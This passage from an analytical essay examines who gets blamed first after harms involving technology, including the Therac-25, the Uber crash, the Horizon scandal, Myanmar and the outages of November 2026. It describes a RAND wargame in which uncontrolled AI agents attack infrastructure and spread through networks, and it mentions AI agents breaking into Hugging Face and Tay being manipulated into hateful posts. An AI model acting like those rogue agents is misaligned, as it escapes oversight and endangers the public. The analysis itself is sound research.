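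Leveson and Turner explain that typing speed mattered because the machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a correction typed during that time reached one part of the program but not another. The turntable moved into position for electron treatment, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength, which is about 100 times greater. The screen, however, showed an underdose. In the first Tyler accident, it showed 6 units out of the 202 ordered, so the operator pressed a key to continue and gave the patient a second dose.

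The operator in the first accident at Tyler was easy to blame because she had made a typing error and carried on after a malfunction message. But the machine stopped so often that carrying on was routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in one overdose testified that her instructors had led her to think overdosing a patient was virtually impossible. On the day of the accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the Tyler operator could neither see nor hear the patient.

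The best argument in her favour comes from an older machine, the Therac-20, which contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, new students kept triggering it with clumsy corrections. They blew fuses but hurt nobody, because separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. In the newer machine, AECL relied largely on software for this protection. People made much the same mistakes on both machines, so the newer machine's design made those mistakes dangerous.

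Elish treats the Therac-25 as an exception to her pattern, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She puts the delay at nearly two years. But the New York Times headline she quotes, which blamed a computer mistake, was published on 21 June 1986, little more than a year after the first overdose. Her broader point still holds, because Hager had already traced the fault when it appeared.

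AECL's denials lasted for ten months after the first overdose. The next explanation, a single programming error, lasted about nine months, until a second patient at Yakima received an overdose through a different software fault in January 1987. Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts of the accidents "blamed them on a software error and stopped there". Correcting each error as it turned up still left patients relying on software that nothing else checked.

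### The Uber crash: from the victim to the driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not on a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash "would have been difficult to avoid", whether a human or the computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Jenkins (2018) reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* that Moir also said the driver could apparently have done little. She was relying on video from the car's cameras and on what Vasquez had told the police.

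Herzberg, rather than the operator, was blamed first, and she could not respond because the crash had killed her. Phoenix New Times' *Federal Authorities Arrive in Tempe to Investigate Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash* reports that on 20 March a police commander said the Chronicle had taken some of the chief's words out of context and that it was too early to say who was more responsible. By then, media around the world had repeated the chief's conclusions.

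Tempe police chief Moir had called the self-driving Uber crash "unavoidable". About three months after the crash, her own detectives called it "entirely avoidable" in their report of 21 June. The police asked for a manslaughter charge against Vasquez, the operator, who was now the main suspect, as Elish would expect. Records showed that Vasquez's phone had been streaming the television show *The Voice* up to the minute of the crash. In Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*, Moir conceded that she had used the word "unavoidable" and perhaps should have worded it differently.

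The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, took 20 months to publish its full findings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), says the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

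The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car's standard braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

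The video that had persuaded the police chief was also misleading. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much farther than the recording suggested.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and she was looking down from six seconds before the impact until about one second before. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her at a lower speed. They listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision as contributing causes. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it did not make effective use of the in-car camera to monitor them. The board called Vasquez's long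 distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that nearly always works.

By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, but prosecutors do. In March 2019, a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

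Vasquez was a crumple zone in one sense, because she alone faced criminal charges for a failure to which Uber had contributed. But she had a steering wheel, a brake and several seconds to use them, which gave her much more control than the Therac-25's operator had. Uber had a different kind of control because it could change the design of every car at once. After the crash, it told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. That is the company's own estimate, but if it is even roughly right, Uber could have prevented the death without asking more of its operators.

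### Horizon: when the accuser owns the records

The longest-lasting of these mistakes involved Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu that Britain's state-owned Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of these branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told them to make up the difference. It also prosecuted many of them itself, as English law allows. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases based on Horizon, including some that other prosecutors brought.

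In case after case, the Post Office first concluded that the sub-postmaster had been careless or dishonest, relying mainly on Horizon's own figures. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, followed the instructions, and saw it double. According to the Court of Appeal's 2021 judgment in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Post Office's investigator reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office still charged her with theft, then dropped the charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money.

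This case has all the steps towards a moral crumple zone. Horizon did the accounts, and Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, but the sub-postmaster was the one named person who signed the accounts. The Post Office treated sub-postmasters as contractually liable for shortfalls. From 2000, English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had no access to the data that might have provided that evidence.

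The Post Office also had an interest in blaming sub-postmasters rather than Horizon. It employed the investigators, brought the prosecutions and was the supposed victim, and it had spent heavily on the software. Its staff told many sub-postmasters who called that nobody else was having trouble. Each conviction then became a reason to trust Horizon in the next case. After a jury convicted the sub-postmaster Seema Misra in 2010, one of the Post Office's lawyers wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon.

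The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm the Post Office had hired, reported two defects that had affected 76 branches. Its interim report also said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office emphasized that finding, although the investigation was unfinished.

The courts finally rejected this account. More than 550 claimants sued, which gave their lawyers access to Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, "was not remotely robust" and that its errors could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. Some sub-postmasters had been disputing the figures since 2000, nearly two decades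 before the 2019 ruling.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams had heard from families who linked 13 suicides to Horizon. He could not establish the link in every case, but considered it a real possibility.

The Horizon scandal illustrates how long a false explanation can last when the organisation that gives it also holds the records that would refute it. It is poor evidence that people can't understand complicated machines, because Horizon was ordinary software with ordinary faults, and anyone with its error logs could have explained many of the shortfalls.

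### Myanmar: hatred and the system that ranked it

Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar is a harder case, because the people who were blamed first had done something wrong. On 25 August 2017, after a Rohingya armed group attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys in the refugee camps that at least 6,700 Rohingya had died violently in the first month.

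For most people online in Myanmar, Facebook was effectively the internet, and many posts there called the Rohingya dogs, invaders and worse. The first explanation to take hold was that hateful users had misused a neutral service. Facebook gave this explanation in March 2018, after the chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media had played a determining role in the crisis. The company said that hate speech had no place on Facebook and that it worked hard to keep it off, which treated users as the cause of the harm and deleting their posts as the remedy.

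The evidence was in the posts, which anyone could read. The public could not see the ranking system, the software that orders each user's posts and suggests pages and videos. Facebook had designed it largely to increase engagement, meaning clicks, comments and shares.

Some of the apparent users turned out to belong to the army, so the hatred blamed on users was partly an official campaign. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had run fan pages for pop stars and other harmless-looking accounts and used them to spread hatred. In 2024 a UN body that collects evidence for future trials described a covert network of 43 military-linked pages that carried more than 10,000 hateful posts in the second half of 2017.

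In its full report in September 2018, the fact-finding mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and its response "slow and ineffective". Reuters had reported that in early 2015 the company had only two reviewers who could read Burmese. In November 2018, after a report it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence, but this was mostly an admission about moderation. Amnesty International made the full case against the ranking system only in September 2022, five years after the killings. In *The Social Atrocity*, it argued that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya.

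Much of Amnesty's evidence came from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from the company. In one from 2019, employees wrote that they had compelling evidence that recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were a significant reason hate speech flourished on the platform. Another, from 2020, discussed a video of Wirathu, a monk notorious for his sermons against Muslims. More than 70 per cent of the video's views came from people the software had suggested it to after a different video.

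These documents are good evidence of amplification, because the company's own staff wrote them with access to its data. But the first is about Facebook in general and the second is about a video watched years after the exodus, so neither measures what the ranking system did in Myanmar in August 2017. The researcher Raymond Serrato studied about 15,000 posts by supporters of a Buddhist nationalist group and found that interactions rose by about 200 per cent when the violence began. The posts may have contributed to the violence, the violence may have prompted the posts, or both. The finding also doesn't separate what the software promoted from what members would have shared anyway.

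The UN mission investigated the killings by interviewing 875 victims and witnesses and studying satellite images of burned villages. It concluded that soldiers had carried out most of the killing in a planned operation, and named the generals it wanted prosecuted. Soldiers under orders don't need Facebook posts to make them shoot, but years of hateful posts may have made such orders easier to give, neighbours readier to help and the rest of the country readier to approve. The mission took the connection seriously enough to ask for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence, so it did not regard the matter as settled.

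Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz tested a similar connection in Germany. They found that attacks on refugees rose with hostile posts mainly in towns where many people used Facebook, and that the relationship weakened during internet or Facebook outages. A comparable study of Myanmar would need data, most of which Meta holds, on who saw which posts, where they lived and how many of the posts the software had recommended.

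In its reply to Amnesty's report, Meta said that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's army accountable for its crimes and that it had voluntarily given data to UN investigators. This reply places responsibility for the killings on the people who committed them, where the evidence is strongest. It does not address the charge that Facebook amplified hateful content, which could be true even if no soldier had used Facebook.

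People who call for murder are not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because they control what they write. They resemble one because people could see their posts but not how software ranked them. A man who wrote a hateful post is responsible for writing it, but if software then showed it to a million people, his hatred doesn't explain why so many saw it.

### When the operator is at fault

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings airliner flew into a mountain in the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board. Two days later a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had crashed it on purpose. This early explanation blamed the person nearest to the controls of a highly automated plane, and the French investigators' final report confirmed it a year later.

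The prosecutor had better evidence than Tempe's police chief. The cockpit recording captured the captain banging on the locked door while someone inside breathed steadily. The flight data showed that someone had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, so it had not malfunctioned. Investigators later found that Lubitz had briefly chosen the same setting on the outward flight that morning. The recorders kept the human's commands separate from the machine's response, so nobody had to rely on the airline's or the manufacturer's account.

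Independent evidence mattered just as much to the Court of Appeal when it heard the sub-postmasters' cases in 2021. Of the 42 people who appealed, three lost because the cases against them had not depended on Horizon's reliability. The court quashed the convictions of the other 39, in whose cases it found no independent proof that any money had gone missing. When an operator is accused on the basis of a machine's records, an investigator can similarly ask whether there would still be a case if the machine were wrong.

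It also helps to reconstruct what the operator could see and do at the time. At Tyler, the screen showed too little radiation while the patient was receiving a lethal amount, and the operator could not have discovered this by being more careful. Vasquez, by contrast, could have seen the danger by looking up. After Three Mile Island, what the operators should have done seemed obvious in hindsight, so investigators had to work out which gauges they had lacked.

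Another approach is to put other trained people in the same position. If many of them make the same mistake, as the students in Chicago did, disciplining one operator will not prevent the next accident. The number of cases can be a similar clue, without an experiment. If hundreds of shopkeepers with clean records appear to start stealing after their employer installs a new accounting system, investigators should examine the system.

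Vasquez's case is difficult because these tests lead to different conclusions. An attentive driver would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg, so Vasquez was at fault. But many people left alone to watch a machine that rarely fails will stop paying attention, so Uber was also at fault for depending on one person to do it.

In the hypothetical hospital where pumps kill forty patients overnight, the pumps' manufacturer might say that a nurse had approved every dose. An investigator would need to know what her screen displayed, how many requests she had to handle that night, and whether pressing "refuse" would have stopped the pump. If the log recorded only that she pressed "approve", she would look guilty whatever the answers were.

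## When is an outside enemy suspected, or AI blamed by mistake?

When an AI system causes harm, people may wrongly blame a foreign government or a hidden attacker. Either is much harder to question than the operator of a machine, and accusing one can commit a country to actions it cannot undo. Officials and analysts faced this danger in an exercise in 2025. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame an AI system for a failure it did not cause, as they did in a run of computer failures in November 2026.

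### Twenty-six dead and no known attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times over two months, starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asked them to agree on a recommendation.

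In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody could tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, a briefer told them that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

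In all four runs, the players spent part of the first turn discussing who had probably done it, because their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | What the players thought the response required | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and acting first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desired member |
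| A rogue AI agent | Locking down networks quickly, before the agent spread further | Essential partner |

The United States could not follow the first and third rows together. Working with China to lock down networks would mean sharing information about weaknesses in both countries' systems, and Chinese officials would be very unlikely to do that while American forces were mobilising near Taiwan. Waiting for proof is also risky. A week of cooperation would give China time to prepare if it was responsible, while an AI agent, if that was the cause, could use a week of confrontation to spread.

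The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. This is dangerous because the most aggressive responses do the most damage if aimed at the wrong party.

The players used the term "no-regret" for responses that would limit the damage no matter who had caused it. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

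But the players doubted that the government could carry them out. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and a selective shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, including some abroad. In two runs, they worried at first about public panic, which disaster researchers have found to be rare. Later they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought the threat justified it, while others pointed out that people might smash equipment the country needed.

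Four scripted runs cannot show how often real officials would suspect China, terrorists or an AI. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes of the discussions and did not report how many players favoured each suspect. The players had also come to a series of exercises about advanced AI, a hint that a real committee would lack. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only one run was played entirely by current or former officials. The designers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

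The script also removed the doubt after a week. In July 2026, Hugging Face's attacker remained unknown for five days after the company's disclosure, and even a firm answer might not have satisfied everyone. An American president who announced that an AI had killed 26 people would have to persuade citizens who still suspected China, and perhaps China too, but no player had to do this. The exercise is much better evidence that the responses conflict, because the conflict follows from what each response involves, not from who was playing.

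### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world for nearly a day. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had failures on the 16th, followed on the 17th by Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists these failures with each organisation's explanation, and none of the organisations blamed hackers.

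Many people suspected an attack. A rumour that the country was about to go dark had started in late October, according to IBTimes UK's *15 Days Until America Goes Dark*, so believers could treat each new failure as a sign that it was coming true. Some security experts were suspicious too. *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day* (Jones, 2026) quotes Rodney Gullatte, whom companies hire to test their defences, as saying that this was "definitely a cyber attack". Stuart Madnick, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more careful but spoke of "particularly peculiar coincidences". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also thought the timing too coincidental. He asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

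They had some reason to worry, because the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of a database that police use to check criminal records. But the cluster of failures was smaller than it looked. IBTimes UK counted 13 organisations with reported faults, but only nine had confirmed a fault. Bank of America and U.S. Bank said their systems were running normally. ABC News traced delays at several banks to the trouble at Chase, so one fault could appear on a list several times.

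Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on 16 November that he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. He pointed out that nobody had claimed responsibility and that officials saw no suspicious traffic. The first reason is weak, since spies seldom announce themselves. The second is better, though it depends on officials looking in the right places. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* notes that the air traffic system's network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker would have needed someone inside an FAA facility.

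### How AI became a suspect

The first AI system suspected was SMART, a tool that combines data on weather, schedules and traffic to recommend changes to flights. The FAA had extended it to all 22 of its main control centres on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. Commentators on cable news soon linked the tool to the ground stop. When reporters asked Mullin about it that night, he said, "you can't rule out anything at this point." Gilmour, in *Company Behind FAA's New AI-Powered ATC Tool Denies It Caused Nationwide Flight*, reported his answer and a denial from the tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence.

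House Democrats had doubted SMART before anything went wrong. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* quotes a letter they sent a month earlier, which warned that the tool might "hallucinate safety-critical information". But SMART only gives advice, and humans decide whether to follow it. Bad advice could have delayed flights or crowded the sky, but it would not easily explain why control centres lost radio and radar. SMART's maker correctly denied responsibility, though it had an obvious interest in doing so.

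On 14 November the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said the agency saw "zero evidence of anything nefarious and zero evidence of anything AI-related". ANI's *Don't believe so* makes clear that he was speaking only about the air traffic failure. Two days later, Mullin told Fox News that AI might be behind the outages in general, which Hindustan Times reported under the headline *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026).

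Mullin's words were less definite than the headline. He was passing on the opinion of an unnamed person in the technology industry, who believed that AI programs which write code and repair themselves were working too fast for older systems to keep up. Mullin offered no evidence for this theory, and in the same interview he called the incidents unrelated. Readers of the headline, however, could reasonably have thought that his department had made a finding.

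### What investigators found

Bedford had a good reason to rule out AI before he knew exactly what had happened. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, had been installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. When the company blocked that site and another in Amarillo, Texas, the network stabilised. This showed where the flood of data came from, though not why it started.

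The flood of 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds disrupted communications and radar feeds at 17 of the 22 centres. On 1 December, Bedford gave Congress the FAA's preliminary explanation, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. He came back on 13 November and had trouble again because the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault he did not know about. He eventually forced the installation through, which set off a cascade of signals on a backup copper line.

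The companies disagree about who was responsible. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between Cisco and Juniper routers. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, Cisco found that L3Harris had put routers with a certain broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network. Juniper's owner says its router did what L3Harris had configured it to do. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, accuses L3Harris of withholding its logs, but L3Harris says it has given full access to them. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

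Duffy also has a stake in the dispute, since he wants $50 billion from Congress, partly to replace L3Harris's network. But the dispute is about which people and machines made a routine job go wrong, and nobody in it has blamed AI or an enemy. A very similar failure happened in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor caused hundreds of flight delays and cancellations.

### An indirect role for AI?

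By 18 November, officials and security experts were suggesting a less direct connection. AI tools had made it much easier to find flaws that an attacker could use to get into a system. Organisations then rushed to install patches to fix them, and some patches broke the systems they were meant to protect. In this explanation, the AI tools work properly, and the harm comes from the patching they made necessary.

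There is good evidence that patching had increased. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys cited in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive told the newspaper that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. But a general increase in risky updates does not prove that an update caused any particular failure.

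The NSA's outage is the best case for the theory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to patches for PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, and said that some systems had not come back up as expected afterwards. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cited several sources who also linked the outage to the patches. CBS News reported that AI had helped to find the two flaws being patched. The NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include patches but does not suggest an emergency.

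It is also unclear how much AI contributed to finding the PHP flaws. AND Magazine's *Part 2* cites a report that one security firm found one of the two flaws with an OpenAI model, while another firm independently found both. If people would have found the flaws at about the same time without AI, the NSA would have needed the same patches anyway.

| Organisation | Explanation given | Evidence of a role for AI |
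|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A software bug dating from July, rerouted traffic and reduced capacity | Microsoft found no AI interference |
| FAA, 13 November | Bad installation and configuration of a router | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A "software bug" | Unknown |
| United Airlines, 16 November | A "technology issue" | Unknown |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Unknown, as Apple has not said what the update was for |
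| NSA, 17 November | Maintenance, which officials linked to PHP patches | Indirect, through the discovery of the flaws |

UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the "Cyberapocalypse" on November 17* (2026) is the source for Microsoft's explanation. Neither Microsoft's explanation nor the FAA's includes an urgent security patch. The FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper connection because the line was about to go out of service. Unnamed sources told the news site Nextgov that most of the outages were connected with AI-driven patching, but the published evidence establishes this for one outage at most.

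The direct and indirect theories also suggest different remedies. Someone who thinks AI crashed the systems will want to switch it off. If rushed patches crashed them, switching off defenders' AI tools would leave flaws for attackers to find first. Organisations would do better to test patches in stages and keep a way to reverse them. Mullin suggested that companies should warn customers before taking systems down for large updates.

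### Reconciling the dates and flight counts

Published figures for the length of the ground stop vary widely, mostly because sources measured different things. The technical trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 13 November, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., so "more than four hours" and "nearly five hours" are both about right. At least one later summary dates the router failure to 12 November, the day of Microsoft's outage. The series has no agreed start or end date, since IBTimes UK counted from 11 November and Jones continued to the 22nd.

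The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Major airlines accounted for 9,082 of these, which is probably the source of Jalopnik's "over 9,000". The FAA warned that the ground stop did not cause all the cancellations. The flight tracker FlightAware counted more than 5,000 on the Saturday. The two days total about 17,500, so the "more than 18,000" in The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) probably covers the whole weekend.

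Another figure, 3,500, seems to have changed meaning. AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation* gives it as the number of flights grounded. But *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, Rahmanan (2026) and UA.News all give it as the number of aircraft already in the air, all of which landed safely.

### The same evidence, a different suspect

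Madnick and Schumer argued that so many failures in a few days were unlikely to be a coincidence. But an unlikely coincidence can still be the best explanation if the alternatives were even less likely to begin with. To compare explanations using Bayes' rule, an analyst multiplies the probability of each one before the event (the prior) by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true (the likelihood). Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities.

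The following numbers are invented. Suppose several large organisations fail in the same week. An analyst considers three explanations: ordinary faults, a coordinated attack and a rogue AI. She estimates that such a week has a probability of 0.05 if there are only ordinary faults, and 0.30 under either of the other explanations. She then calculates the probability of each explanation twice, using her priors from before and after a well-known AI incident.

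| | Ordinary faults | Attack | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of such a week | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Prior before the AI incident | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| **Result before the incident** | **60%** | **32%** | **8%** |
| Prior after the AI incident | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| **Result after the incident** | **43%** | **25%** | **32%** |

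Ordinary faults are the most probable explanation in both cases. But if the analyst looks for a culprit, she suspects an attacker in the first case and an AI in the second, although the evidence is the same. The week of failures is equally likely under an attack and a rogue AI, so her ranking of the two depends entirely on what she believed beforehand. To tell them apart, she would need evidence that is more likely under one than the other, such as a ransom demand or a log of the AI's commands.

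After an incident caused by AI, it can be reasonable to consider AI a more likely cause of later ones, but it is hard to know how much more likely. Once AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, it was no longer sensible to treat such a break-in as almost impossible. In a poll taken before the outages, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The question was about AI in general, so the result does not show whom people would suspect after a particular failure, but it suggests that many were ready to consider AI.

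The likelihood of 0.05 for ordinary faults may also be too low, because it assumes that the faults are largely unrelated. If many organisations are installing urgent patches in the same month, their systems are more likely to fail together without any attacker. Raising the figure to 0.20 makes ordinary faults 86 per cent probable with the first set of priors and 75 per cent with the second. The patching theory would therefore make an innocent explanation more probable, even though AI is part of the theory. The example has no separate column for the patching theory or for a human attacker who uses AI, so their share of the probability goes to the explanations it does include.

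### Bhopal and the unnamed saboteur

The best-known precedent for a company blaming a disaster on sabotage is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid. The reaction heated the tank, and about 40 tonnes of gas escaped over the city. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant.

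Union Carbide's investigators suggested in March 1985 that someone might have caused the Bhopal leak deliberately. By 1986 the company was arguing that a disgruntled worker had connected a water hose to the tank. Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consultancy working for Union Carbide, made the fullest case for this in "Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents: Bhopal as a Case Study" (1988). A supervisor had told investigators that a pressure gauge was missing from the tank the next morning, which would have left an opening for a hose. Kalelkar also found that staff had altered the plant's logs.

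The rival explanation is that the water came from routine cleaning. Workers were washing out pipes that evening without first inserting the metal discs that stop water from travelling further. In 1985, the Indian government's scientific team, led by Srinivasan Varadarajan, thought this water had probably reached the tank through connecting pipes. Kalelkar replied that the water would have had to fill a long stretch of pipe and pass closed valves, and that part of the pipework was dry when investigators drilled into it two months later.

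Kalelkar's objections to the washing theory are serious and rest partly on physical evidence, but his case against the worker is weaker. It relies on interviews, many conducted long after the event, and altered logs could mean that frightened staff were hiding a mistake. Union Carbide did not publicly name the man, and no court tried him, so he never had a chance to answer the accusation. The company was also facing lawsuits in which blaming a saboteur would have helped its defence. Even on Kalelkar's account, the worker probably meant to spoil the tank's contents, not to kill anyone.

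Even if a saboteur let the water into the tank, that would not explain why so much gas escaped. The plant's managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration, which would have slowed the reaction whether the water came from a saboteur's hose or a badly prepared wash. The flare tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service for repairs, and the scrubber meant to neutralise the gas could not handle such a large release. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former executives and staff of the Indian firm of causing death by negligence.

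## What decides which explanation comes first?

At least five conditions might decide which account of a harm comes first: who holds the evidence, whom reporters can quote before their deadline, who would have to pay damages, who was harmed, and which stories about machines the audience already knows. For example, when Union Carbide suggested in March 1985 that someone might have caused the Bhopal leak deliberately, its investigators had already examined the plant and the company was facing lawsuits. Either fact could help explain why sabotage was among the early explanations.

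To study these conditions, some researchers tally who is held responsible in news stories and social media posts, and others ask volunteers to assign blame in invented cases. Most of the news studies cover weeks or years of reporting, not the first hours, so they are better at showing which explanations became common than which came first.

### Microsoft's account of Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter and learned from the people who wrote to it. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company first said that some users had decided to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", then apologised a day later (WNIJ, 2016). Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, praised the apology because Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of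 time". But in the same statement Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" by some users.

News coverage reported the attack more often than the admission. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 news stories in Spanish and English. Forty per cent of the stories held Twitter users responsible, and 17 per cent Microsoft. A third described an orchestrated attack, and 14 per cent a failure of Tay's learning software. A third treated Tay as a person or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed. Only 12 per cent counted women or the ethnic and religious groups Tay had insulted among the victims.

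Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's view. That conclusion may be a little too strong, because reporters could read the hostile messages on Twitter. But they could not see how Microsoft had tested Tay or prepared it for abuse. The same imbalance existed in Myanmar, where anyone could read the hateful posts but only Facebook could examine its ranking system. Microsoft's statements show that the attack explanation appeared in the first days, and the 56 stories, which date from April 2016 onwards, show that it lasted.

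Other cases suggest that whoever holds the records shapes the first account. The Post Office had Horizon's figures, and AECL had the design of the Therac-25. In July 2026 Hugging Face gave the first account of the break-in because it had its own records of it. Its account was weakest on who the attacker was, which those records didn't establish. But these are famous cases, and some became famous because the first account was wrong. Researchers would need a sample of ordinary incidents to learn how often the holder of the evidence gives the first account, and how often that account is right.

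### Whom the press quotes

A company with a press office can answer a reporter within the hour, while an independent expert may know nothing yet. This should give companies an advantage in the first stories, but over longer periods they seem to share the debate about responsibility with others.

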